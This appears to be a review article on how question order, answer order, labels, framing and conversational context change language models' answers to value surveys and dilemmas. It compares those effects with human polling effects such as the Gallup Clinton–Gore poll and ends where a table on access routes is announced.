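# Question order, framing and context effects in measuring the values and preferences of language models

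## What is measured when a language model is asked about its values?

Context effects are changes in an answer caused by how a question is asked rather than what it asks. Pollsters have documented for decades that people answer the same question differently when it follows a different question, when its options are reversed, or when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Large language models show such effects too. This matters because researchers now give these models survey questions and moral dilemmas to compare the values of different models, simulate human survey respondents, and judge how a model might act once people rely on it. Some psychologists describe the human effects with the mathematics of quantum theory, which they use only as a theory of probability, without claiming that quantum physics is at work in the brain. A few researchers have begun to try the same mathematics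 on language models.

### Three ways of asking

Any procedure that gets a model to state or reveal a value, a preference or a judgment is an *elicitation*. Three formats are common.

Rating-scale items come directly from psychology. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the PVQ-40, a questionnaire of 40 short statements. It measures the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, tradition and benevolence. The model rates each statement from 1 ("Not at all like me") to 6 ("Very much like me"). The score for a value is the model's average rating on the items for that value minus its average over the whole questionnaire, which corrects for a general habit of rating high or low.

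A forced-choice question requires a model to pick one of two options. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that asks which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, "is more important to uphold". The test covers every pair of 16 values and ranks the values by how often each is chosen. This format produces a ranking even though a model may have few clear preferences among the values. When Mahajan and colleagues added the options "equal" and "it depends", models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model.

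Scenarios present a decision without naming the values involved. In one of the 3,000 that Huang and colleagues drew from Reddit, a separated parent learns that the other parent will take their three-year-old to play on a bouncy castle in a new girlfriend's garden, although the parents had agreed to talk before introducing the child to a new partner. The model picks one of four pieces of advice: insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to revisit the agreement, focus on the child's fun, or appeal to shared family traditions. Each option represents a different Schwartz value, and the researchers count how often the model's choices favour each value.

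Different question formats can give different results for the same model. Huang and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.32 between a model's questionnaire profile and its scenario profile, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people who did both. A correlation over ten values is a coarse measure, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found that rating items and scenario items for the same traits ranked the models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −0.067). A claim about a model's values is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the format used to measure them.

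### Two ways of recording the answer

The obvious way to record a model's answer is to sample text, which means letting the model write a reply, noting its choice, and repeating. Huang and colleagues, for example, ran each of five versions of their PVQ-40 prompt ten times and shuffled the statements on every run. A setting called temperature controls how random the replies are. Near zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time, while at 1 it draws words according to its unmodified probabilities.

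The other way skips the writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could produce next. A *next-token readout* takes those probabilities at the place where the answer belongs and treats them as the model's distribution of answers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes the usual steps: request the 20 most probable first tokens, keep those that are answer letters, and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. With two options the calculation is

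P(A | A or B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.20, and other words the remaining 0.20. The readout rescales the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1, which gives 75% for A and 25% for B. This omits the probability on other words, which may include the opening words of a refusal.

For short answers, repeated sampling and the probability readout can agree almost perfectly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* found a correlation of 0.999 between trait scores from 30 sampled runs and those from the readout in the seven models that exposed their probabilities. The two methods give different results when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the first token is then the start of the reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that first-token probabilities do not measure such a model's final answer. A readout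 can also be saturated, meaning that it is so close to 0 or 1 that it carries hardly any information beyond the top answer.

### Order, wording and role

Four kinds of change to a prompt are easy to confuse. A single question about choosing between privacy and truthfulness is enough to show how they differ.

- A *question order effect* occurs if the choice changes because another question, say about a leak of medical records, came first.
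- An *answer order effect* occurs if the choice changes when the prompt lists truthfulness before privacy, or swaps the labels A and B.
- A *framing effect* occurs if the choice changes with wording that leaves the facts and the logic alone, such as asking which of the two it would be worse to give up.
- The wider conversation or role covers everything else in front of the question: a long chat on another subject, or an instruction to answer as a retired farmer.

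Unlike the rest, a role often should change the answer. Someone who asks a model to speak as a farmer wants a farmer's opinion. But swapping the labels on the options should not change a settled preference between privacy and truthfulness.

Framing effects also need to be distinguished from the effects of adding a new consideration to a question, as two examples from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* show. In 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Pew treats the two versions as asking about the same thing, so the gap is a framing effect. In January 2003, support for military action in Iraq fell from 68% to 43% when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The added clause introduces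 a new consideration, so a person can answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent.

How the researcher presents the questions determines which of these effects can arise. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three modes in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models. In *fresh* presentation, each question gets a new conversation. In *sequential* presentation, the questions follow one another in a single conversation, where the earlier answers stay visible. In *all-at-once* presentation, which survey researchers call a battery, one prompt contains every question and the model answers them all in one reply. The model has therefore already processed question 40 when it answers question 1. In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues ask the model to assess each statement independently, but the other 39 statements are still part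 of the input.

Kreutner and colleagues tested the three modes on 16 questions from an American election survey about warm or cool feelings towards social groups. They simulated 7,530 participants with ten models, producing nearly 11 million answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the all-at-once mode brought the spread of answers within population groups about 8% closer to the human data than fresh presentation did, and it needed one call to the model instead of 16. Accuracy for individual participants barely changed, and one of the smaller models did best with fresh presentation. People answer a survey in one sitting, so their answers also contain order effects, and matching those answers is a different aim from measuring a model's values free of such effects.

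### The Clinton and Gore poll

The standard human example comes from a Gallup poll of 6–7 September 1997, described in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013). Gallup asked half of the 1,002 respondents "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then the same question about Al Gore, his vice president. It asked the other half about Gore first.

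| Share answering "yes" | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

The poll asked each random half of its sample in only one order, so it cannot show which individuals would have answered differently in the other. With about 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is roughly three points, so chance alone would seldom produce shifts of seven and eight points. The data also fit a regularity called the QQ equality, under which the share of people who give different answers about the two men is the same in both orders.

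Clinton's rating rose when the question about him followed one about the more trusted Gore, and Gore's fell when the order was reversed. Psychologists call this *assimilation*. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *The Inclusion/Exclusion Model*, define it as a judgment that moves in the direction of its context, so favourable context makes the evaluation more favourable and unfavourable context makes it less so. In *contrast*, the judgment moves the other way. Pew Research Center uses "contrast" for any order that widens the difference between two answers. In October 2003, it found that 37% of people supported legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married couples when no question about same-sex marriage came first, and 45% did when one came immediately before.

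Bringing the same person to mind can raise or lower people's opinion of a group, depending on the question asked. *The Construction of Attitudes* (Schwarz and Bohner, 2001) describes an experiment about Colin Powell, then a highly respected American general. People thought better of the Republican Party after being asked which party Powell had joined, and worse of it after being asked which party had offered to run him for president, an offer he declined. In Schwarz and Bohner's explanation, people who think of Powell as a Republican include him in their picture of the party, while people who think of his refusal leave him out and use him as a standard against which the party looks worse.

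Many survey researchers concluded from findings like this one that people form some of their attitudes while they answer. Respondents must work out what the question means, search their memory, form a judgment, fit it to the available options, and perhaps adjust it for the interviewer. Schwarz and Bohner argue that respondents rarely have a judgment ready and that they stop searching their memory once they have enough to answer. A recent question makes some considerations easier to recall. Answers are stable to the extent that the same considerations come to mind in any setting.

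Some researchers disagree, holding that people have stable attitudes and that surveys measure them with error. Others, such as the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, take a position in between. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises their 1992 model, in which an answer is an average over the considerations that the respondent happens to sample at that moment. Schwarz and Bohner concede that, with a few plausible assumptions, each view fits the available data. So even in people, an order effect alone does not show whether the respondent had a settled attitude.

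### Why a language model can show order effects

The mechanism in a language model is easier to state. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes the relevant class of models as autoregressive: they define a probability distribution over the next token given the preceding text. All of the preceding text counts. In a fresh conversation the answer to a second question has the probability

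P(answer 2 | question 2),

and in a sequential one it has the probability

P(answer 2 | question 1, answer 1, question 2).

The model computes these from different inputs, and nothing in its design forces them to be equal. Requiring them to be equal in every case would be undesirable, because a chatbot that ignored the earlier part of a conversation could not handle a follow-up question.

Both the earlier question and the earlier answer can affect a later answer. Kang measures the effect of the earlier answer by writing each possible first answer into the conversation, reading the probabilities of the answers to the second question, and weighting the results by how probable each first answer was. In an invented example, a model says yes about Clinton with probability 0.5, and then yes about Gore with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.4 after a no. Its overall probability of saying yes about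 Gore when that question comes second is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. If the probability is 0.68 in a fresh conversation, the order effect is minus eight percentage points.

These conditional probabilities need not form one consistent set of opinions. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. For two sets of three survey questions, they fed each generated answer back in as a known answer to predict the next, then repeated the process with the last two questions reversed. If all the predictions had described one underlying population, both orders would have produced the same combinations of answers. The combinations differed for both sets of questions.

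A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, and an earlier conversation doesn't affect a new one unless the product stores notes and inserts them into the new prompt. Researchers can therefore ask the same model the same two questions in either order, or each question alone, as often as they like. Gallup did not have this option with its human respondents.

### One model is not a population

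Gallup's 50% for Clinton was a share of the people it polled, whereas a figure of 50% from a language model describes one system. A thousand sampled answers from the model all come from the same distribution, so they estimate it more precisely but add no new respondents. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental-health patients, likewise says of its own data that repeated runs with one patient description measure the model's distribution of responses and are "not a sample of distinct individuals".

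A figure of 60% can mean that six in ten people hold a view firmly, or that each person would express it six times in ten. Wu and Xiao therefore distinguish how likely one person is to give an answer from how common that answer is in a population, and they hold that only a comparison with survey data can show whether the two match. Sometimes they differ widely. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, Jev predicted that 16% would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but 56% did in the survey.

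Repeating the questions does little to reduce such errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) ran four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic twice each on 961 survey items. The errors of the two runs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, and averaging the runs improved on the better one by only 1% to 3%.

Researchers often try to create variety by giving the model a different personal profile for each simulated respondent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) did this with 37 models and the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The simulated employees' answers varied less within a questionnaire than the real employees' answers (a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19), and a simple classifier could almost always tell the two groups apart.

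Pooling different models does not reproduce the variety of a human population either. In Huang and colleagues' scenarios, the value profiles of ten models from American and Chinese companies all correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000.

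## Does an earlier question change a model's answer to a later one?

An earlier question often changes a model's later answers, but the size and direction of the change differ between models. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people and models answered the same questions in randomised order.

### Near and far housing sites

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes its human data from an American survey about affordable housing. Each of the 843 respondents considered two proposed developments in random order, one an eighth of a mile from home and the other two miles away. For each site, they rated their support from 1 to 4, said how they would vote in a referendum, and judged six likely effects.

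Cai and colleagues gave the same questions to eight open-weight models. They told each model to answer as a Democrat, Republican or Independent who rented, had a mortgage or owned a home outright. They ran 40 sessions for every combination of party, housing status and question order, or 720 sessions per model.

Their main measure has two steps:

gap = support for the near site − support for the far site

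contrast = average gap among owners − average gap among renters

Cai and colleagues calculated the contrast within each party and averaged the three results. People's support was 0.465 points lower for the near site, and their contrast was −0.285, so owners objected to nearness more than renters did. Qwen 2.5 14B, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model, came closest with −0.242. It was the only model to meet the standard for a match set in advance, a margin of 0.20 points either way.

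That match depends on averaging the two orders. Qwen's contrast was 0.367 higher when the near site came first. Each order had the same number of sessions, so the pooled figure is the average of the two. The contrast must therefore have been about −0.06 with the near site first, meaning owners and renters reacted almost alike, and about −0.43 with the far site first. The same arithmetic gives the last column of the table for the other models whose contrast changed significantly with order.

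| | Contrast, both orders pooled | Size of the shift between orders | Approximate contrast in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.285 | 0.036 | −0.27 and −0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.242 | 0.367 | −0.06 and −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.133 | 0.367 | −0.05 and +0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.069 | 0.163 | +0.01 and −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.00 and −0.10 |

A researcher who used only one question order could therefore conclude either that Llama's simulated owners mind a nearby project much less than its simulated renters do or that the two groups hardly differ, depending on the order.

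The human shift of +0.036 did not differ significantly from zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.169 to +0.235, so people could have a shift as large as Gemma's or Mistral's that this survey failed to detect. A model's shift is easier to detect because its simulated respondents vary so little. For Qwen, the variance of the answers within a group was typically about a tenth of the human variance. Cai and colleagues warn that they did not test the models' shifts against the human one, so their results cannot establish that any model is more sensitive to order than people are. Qwen's shift lies outside the human interval, though, which makes a real difference plausible for that model.

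### What the gap between two answers can hide

A small shift in the gap doesn't mean that the two questions left each other alone. Let N and F be the ratings of the near and far sites when each comes first. Let *a* be the change in the far site's rating when it follows the near one, and *b* the change in the near site's rating when it follows the far one. Then:

near site first: gap = N − (F + *a*)

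far site first: gap = (N + *b*) − F

difference between the orders = −(*a* + *b*)

Suppose people judge each site by comparison with the one before, so the far site gains 0.3 points after the near one and the near site loses 0.3 points after the far one. Then *a* + *b* is zero and the gap is the same in both orders, even though each question affected the answer to the other. Assimilation effects of equal size cancel in the same way.

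This happened in the Clinton and Gore poll. Both men's ratings shifted with the order, yet Gore led Clinton by 10 points among respondents who were asked about Clinton first and by 11 among those who were asked about Gore first. The gap alone would show almost no sign of one of the best-known order effects in polling. The housing respondents may likewise have compared the two sites without shifting the contrast. Comparing ratings of the same site when it comes first and when it comes second would test this.

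The gap does reveal a general tendency to rate any second item higher or lower. Qwen 2.5 7B seems to have had a strong one. Its average gap was close to zero (+0.029), which looks like indifference to distance, but the gap differed by 0.897 points between the two orders, so it must have been about −0.42 in one and +0.48 in the other. On average, a site's rating changed by about 0.45 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, just because it came second. Llama's gap differed by almost as much between the orders, 0.861 points.

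This also limits counterbalancing, which means using every order equally often and averaging the results. The average of the two gaps above is N − F + (*b* − *a*)/2. A tendency to raise or lower whichever rating comes second by the same amount drops out, because *a* and *b* are then equal, but comparison and assimilation effects remain. In the Gallup poll, Gore leads by 18 points when only each half's first answer is used, and by 10.5 points when the two orders are averaged. To learn what a model answers without an earlier question, a researcher has to ask each question in a fresh conversation.

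### One question at a time, or all together

Comparing fresh conversations with longer ones shows the combined effect of the surrounding questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, in their study of simulated Lithuanian employees, gave five models the same 68 statements in three ways: in a single prompt, in three prompts with one or two questionnaires each, or in twelve prompts with one subscale each. Every prompt repeated the employee's profile. For each of twelve scores, they divided the average change from the single-prompt version by the standard deviation of the changes across 30 simulated employees. The table gives the mean size of this ratio.

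| Model | Three prompts | Twelve prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Repeating an identical questionnaire with 100 simulated employees produced a ratio of about 0.09 through chance alone. Chance differences are larger in smaller samples, so the equivalent for 30 employees is roughly 0.16. All five models exceed 0.16, though Gemini does so only modestly. The ratio doesn't show how many scale points the scores moved. If a model lowers everyone's score by nearly the same small amount, the standard deviation of the changes is tiny and the ratio is large.

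Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that splitting the questionnaire makes the simulated person less consistent, using the single prompt as their standard. The ratios show only that the answers differ, not which version is closer to the real employees or whether a model has any answer that the other statements don't affect.

Kreutner and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and human answers, but their figures also give a lower limit on how far the simulated answers moved when the questions shared a prompt. The distance is the average number of points, on a scale from 0 to 100, by which one set of answers would have to move to match the other. For Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, it was 27.5 points in fresh conversations and 18.2 points when one prompt held all 16 questions, so the two sets of simulated answers must be at least 9.3 points apart. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B,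 the minimum is 1.2 points. The true movement could be greater for both models, since answers can change a great deal while staying equally far from the human ones.

Neither comparison isolates question order, because a single prompt also contains the later questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks that would separate the effect of order from the effect of including other questions. The paper studies models that score business plans on several criteria, where the score on one criterion can affect the next. The first check compares scoring the criteria separately with scoring them together, and the second changes their order when they are scored together. If only the first check finds a difference, the presence of the other criteria matters but their order does not.

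Both checks need repeated runs. Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, asking it to choose between two business plans. Its probability of choosing the first plan, measured in each run, ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. A researcher who ran each order only once could mistake such variation for a 20-point question order effect.

### The effect of the model's own earlier answer

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) separated the effect of a model's first answer from that of the first question. The experiment used six yes/no questions about each of 120 topics, such as sports, foods, animals and occupations. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, a game or physically demanding. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's reply to one question, then measured the probability that the model would answer yes to another.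 The two versions of the conversation differed only in that word.

The measure, which Armstrong calls coupling, uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

coupling = log-odds of a second yes after a first yes − log-odds of a second yes after a first no

Positive coupling means that the first answer makes the same word more likely the second time. Negative coupling makes the opposite word more likely.

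Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, the first answer affected the second in every model. Switching the first answer between yes and no changed the probability of a second yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest. These averages don't show how often a visible answer would change. In about two thirds of the pairs tested in the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants), the model gave one answer a probability of at least 99% when asked the second question alone. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%.

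In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, an earlier yes made a later yes less likely in most pairs of questions. The opposite effect, called positive coupling, was more common in the three base models, which had no instruction tuning. The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% in one version of Qwen3-4B to 100% in Qwen3-0.6B.

Armstrong also examined the long list of numbers that a model computes at each token to represent the text so far. Armstrong subtracted the list after "No" from the list after "Yes" and found that the differences for unrelated topics share a common component, or direction. Removing this component from a range of the model's layers left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a randomly chosen component left at least 75%. The first answer thus changes the model's internal state in much the same way whatever the subject, and the later question largely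 determines whether that change favours yes or no.

Further training seems to affect this second step. Armstrong added a fixed amount of the shared component and measured the share of questions for which this made a yes less likely. The share rose from 0% in base Mistral-7B to 49% in the instruction-tuned version, and from 21% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. As well as recording the previous answer, the component carries part of a general inclination to say yes or no, since removing it from three of the instruction-tuned models also reversed more than a fifth of their answers to questions asked alone.

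Armstrong's results may overstate how much an earlier answer matters in ordinary conversations, because Armstrong inserted both possible first answers, including ones the model would almost never give. If a model says yes to the first question 95% of the time, the effect of a first no hardly matters in practice, however large it is. Kang's weighted measure accounts for this. Armstrong's design also doesn't measure the effect of the first question itself, because both conversations include it.

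Explaining before answering can also change a model's answer. Cai and colleagues compared three versions of the housing questions: a choice alone, a choice followed by a short explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. When Gemma 3 12B chose first, 98.6% of its choices matched those it made without explaining. When it explained first, only 64.7% matched, and every changed choice was less supportive of the housing. Phi-4 14B, a Microsoft model, gave noisier answers. Its choices matched 79.4% of the time when it chose first and 70.3% when it explained first, so much of its apparent change had little to do with the explanation's position.

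### Four possible mechanisms

Repetition is the simplest explanation for carry-over between questions. A model that has written "Yes", or has chosen 4 on a rating scale, might become more likely to give the same answer again. This fits Qwen3-0.6B and base Mistral-7B, where coupling was positive in 100% and 93% of pairs, but not most of the instruction-tuned models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė similarly hypothesize that a model picks one point on a rating scale early and reuses it for similarly worded statements. They calculated the relevant statistics only for questionnaires given in a single prompt, so they could not check whether splitting the questionnaire reduces the effect.

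A different explanation is that the model keeps its answers consistent with positions it has already stated. A model that has called chess a sport would then tend to say no when asked whether it is mainly a hobby, so negative coupling can be coherent. The internal marks left by answers to two questions predict their coupling, and still predict it when Armstrong controls for how similar the questions' wording is, which supports this explanation. But it is hard to reconcile with the effect of changing the prompt. When Armstrong's prompt asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, 12% of pairs had positive coupling, compared with 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. The logical relations between the questions were the same in both cases, so at least in this model, much of the carry-over must come from something other than consistency.

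The third possibility is comparison, in which the first item becomes a standard for judging the second. A project an eighth of a mile away may look worse after one at a comfortable distance. The housing results neither confirm this nor rule it out, because comparison effects that are equal in both directions cancel out of the gap. Comparison also doesn't easily explain the largest shifts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect would have to be much stronger in one direction than in the other, whereas a general tendency to rate whichever site comes second higher, or lower, explains the result directly.

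Finally, answers might drift as a conversation grows longer, whatever the earlier questions are about. Cai and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 14B by placing ten questions from the original survey, eight true-or-false questions about affordable housing, or both before the housing questions. Together, the two sets raised the gap between the near and far sites by 0.289 points over the condition with no extra questions. The reported interaction between the sets (−0.461) implies that their separate effects add up to 0.75 points, so at least one set must have raised the gap more on its own than both did together. If drift simply built up with length, the two sets together would have had the largest effect. The content of the earlier questions therefore probably matters, at least over the few dozen questions of this test. The owner-renter contrast did not change clearly in any condition.

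The extra questions made it harder to get usable answers from Mistral 7B, and only 171 of its 720 sessions produced a complete set. Of the 180 matched sets, 29 were complete in all four conditions, and all 29 came from simulated Democrats. Earlier questions can therefore affect whether a model gives a usable answer, and a researcher who drops the incomplete sets may be left with data from only one simulated party.

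### How far the effects resemble human ones

In both people and models, the direction of an effect depends on the particular questions. The Colin Powell experiment showed this for people, and most of Armstrong's models show positive coupling for some pairs and negative coupling for others. The resemblance is weaker than it sounds, because positive coupling means repeating a word, which is not the same as assimilation. Answering yes to both "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess a game?" need not express a similar opinion of chess.

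Gallup and Armstrong found changes of similar size, but they measured different things. Clinton's and Gore's ratings moved by seven and eight points, and the average change in Armstrong's five largest models was 6 to 12 points. Gallup compared answers to a question asked first with answers to the same question asked second, among people who had given their own first answers, whereas Armstrong compared later answers following two opposite first answers, one of which the model might never have chosen. The housing experiment allows a fairer comparison because people and models faced the same randomised orders, but its human estimate is too imprecise to show whether the effect was larger in people or in models.

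Order effects differ widely between models, even within one family. Coupling was positive in 52% of pairs for Qwen3-4B but only 12% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, although both come from the same base model. An order effect measured in one release therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect in the next.

The absence of an order effect also needs careful interpretation. Cai and colleagues sorted the support ratings into 27 cells by party, housing status and question. In at least half of these cells, Phi-4 gave the same rating in every session, so question order made no difference. Human respondents in the same cells disagreed with one another, so Phi-4's stable ratings did not reproduce the variety that the simulation was supposed to capture.

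## Do the position and labels of the answers change the choice?

Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier questions, but the answer options must still appear in some order, usually labelled with letters or numbers. Survey researchers call a preference for options near the start of a list *primacy* and a preference for options near the end *recency*. Language models can show either, and many also favour a particular label, such as "A", whatever text follows it.

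### Reversing a survey scale

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models from 2024 on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They asked the original questions and versions with ten kinds of changes, including typos, paraphrases, a missing "Don't know" option and a reversed list of answers. They ran each version 25 times, for 167,400 simulated interviews in total.

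All nine models favoured the end of the list. When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed lists of answers, such as those running from "Very important" to "Not important at all", every model became more likely to choose the option that had moved from first place to last. The relative increase ranged from 5% to about 2,000%. The largest was in Llama-3.1-8B, which chose the option more than 20 times as often. Llama must have chosen it less than 5% of the time when it came first, because no option can be chosen more than 100% of the time.

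Reversing the answer options also changed how often some models answered. In the paper's example, the whole list is reversed, so "Don't know" moves from the end to the beginning. The share of refusals and unusable answers fell from 40% to 8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is consistent with a recency bias, but it rose from 15% to 28% in Llama-3.2-1B.

Rupprecht and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change. On four-point scales, reversing the answer order left the distribution unchanged for 80% of questions in Mistral 7B, 60% in Llama-3.3-70B, 44% in Gemini 1.5 Pro and 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. This standard is strict, because a single different answer counts as a change. A model whose answers vary between identical runs will often fail it even if it has no bias, and the smallest Llama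 models varied a lot. The consistent direction of the shift is therefore better evidence of recency bias than these percentages.

People show a weaker and less uniform pattern. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, summarises survey research in which people tend to favour earlier options when they read a question (primacy) and later options when they hear it (recency). Rupprecht and colleagues expected primacy in language models but found recency, as in spoken interviews. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes order effects in human surveys as generally modest, with recency more common than primacy. When it tested models answering as members of particular social groups, reversing the answer scale moved their average answers towards the later options by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

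These comparisons use human results from other surveys. Researchers have also given people and models the same text-classification tasks, and reversing the order of the labels changed the people's judgments less than the models'. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that many models had the opposite bias to people, although they varied the order of the evidence, not the answer options.

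### Two earlier findings

The resemblance to human respondents was already doubtful in the previous generation of models. In 2024, researchers tested nine models, including Meta's Llama 2 series and commercial models from OpenAI, for five response biases known from human surveys. Every model behaved unlike people in some way. Some answers shifted in the opposite direction to the human bias, and others shifted after changes that don't affect people, such as typing errors. The newer models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested also reacted to typing errors, and the recency bias was the only human bias that all of them showed. Removing "Don't know", for example, pushed some smaller models weakly towards the middle of the scale and left most of the larger ones almost unchanged.

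In *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on matters such as education, work and housing. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and the models were biased towards "A". *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that adjusting for these effects moves the answers towards an equal share for every option.

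An even spread is a reasonable result for questions about a household the model doesn't have. On a question about values, it could mean the model has no preference, but the correction can also make a real preference look weaker than it is.

### Separating the label from the content

Changing "A. privacy, B. truthfulness" to "A. truthfulness, B. privacy" gives each value both a new position and a new label. Researchers can separate the two effects by moving only the letters, as in "B. privacy, A. truthfulness". *GYROval* cites a 2024 experiment of this kind in which the preference for labels was stronger than the preference for positions, but adds that researchers still disagree about the direction of the bias. Rupprecht and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of whether each number moved with its option, so their result doesn't show how much of the shift came from position alone.

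*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a correction called PriDe, which treats a model's answer as a combination of a preference for the content and a preference for the label. PriDe estimates the label preference by shuffling the options on a small number of questions, then removes it from the answers to the rest. Log-odds make the idea easy to follow for two options. Let *c* be the model's preference for privacy over truthfulness, and *b* its preference for the label and position of option A over those of option B:

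log-odds of choosing privacy as option A = *c* + *b*

log-odds of choosing privacy as option B = *c* − *b*

Averaging the log-odds from the two answer orders gives *c*, because the bias cancels out. Most researchers average the percentages instead, which gives a different result. If *c* is 1, the model would choose privacy 73% of the time without any bias. With a strong bias of *b* = 3, it chooses privacy 98% of the time when privacy is option A and 12% when it is option B. The average is 55%, which makes a clear preference look like near-indifference.

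Averaging log-odds avoids this distortion only if the two preferences add together in this way. It also fails when the readout is saturated. For example, if a model gives the same written answer in all 20 runs, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

### What counterbalancing hides

Counterbalancing, which averages results over different answer orders, is the standard remedy for answer order effects. *GYROval* describes shuffling the options as the only workable remedy when a model is available only through a commercial service that returns written answers. But models that behave very differently can have the same average over both orders.

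| Hypothetical model | Chooses privacy as option A | Chooses privacy as option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Indifferent between the values | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers privacy, strong bias towards A | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| Prefers privacy, no bias | 73% | 73% | 73% |

A model that always picks A gets the same average as one that is indifferent, so researchers also need to report the results for each order separately. If A always stands for yes, the model that always picks A also satisfies the QQ equality, because it answers yes to both questions whichever question comes first.

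Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in recent models. They wrote 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as loyalty against fairness, and put each one to nine models 40 times in Korean, 20 times with each value labelled B. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so each value received exactly 50%, which looks like perfect balance. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same value 93% of the time.

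Won and colleagues summarise how strongly a model commits itself with a score they call extremity:

extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

Here P is the share of answers that favour one of the two values, across both labellings. The score is 0 if the model splits its answers evenly between the two values in every dilemma, and 1 if it always chooses the same value within each dilemma. They call a dilemma *position-locked* if the model's most common letter is the same under both labellings.

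An indifferent model will sometimes look locked by chance. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce a majority of heads 41.2% of the time, a majority of tails equally often, and otherwise a tie. The chance that two sets of 20 have the same majority is 2 × 0.412², or 34%, so an indifferent model should look locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance readily explains. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which is compatible with indifference. These three models also had the lowest extremity scores. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no locked dilemmas and an extremity of 0.95.

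### The route to the model

The same model could look neutral or committed depending on how Won and colleagues accessed it. They first used the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). They then sent the questions directly through the API, the interface that programmers use, first without reasoning and then with it. They first ran DeepSeek through a general program for running agents, which left the model little room to reason. Each cell in the table gives the extremity score, with the number of locked dilemmas in brackets.

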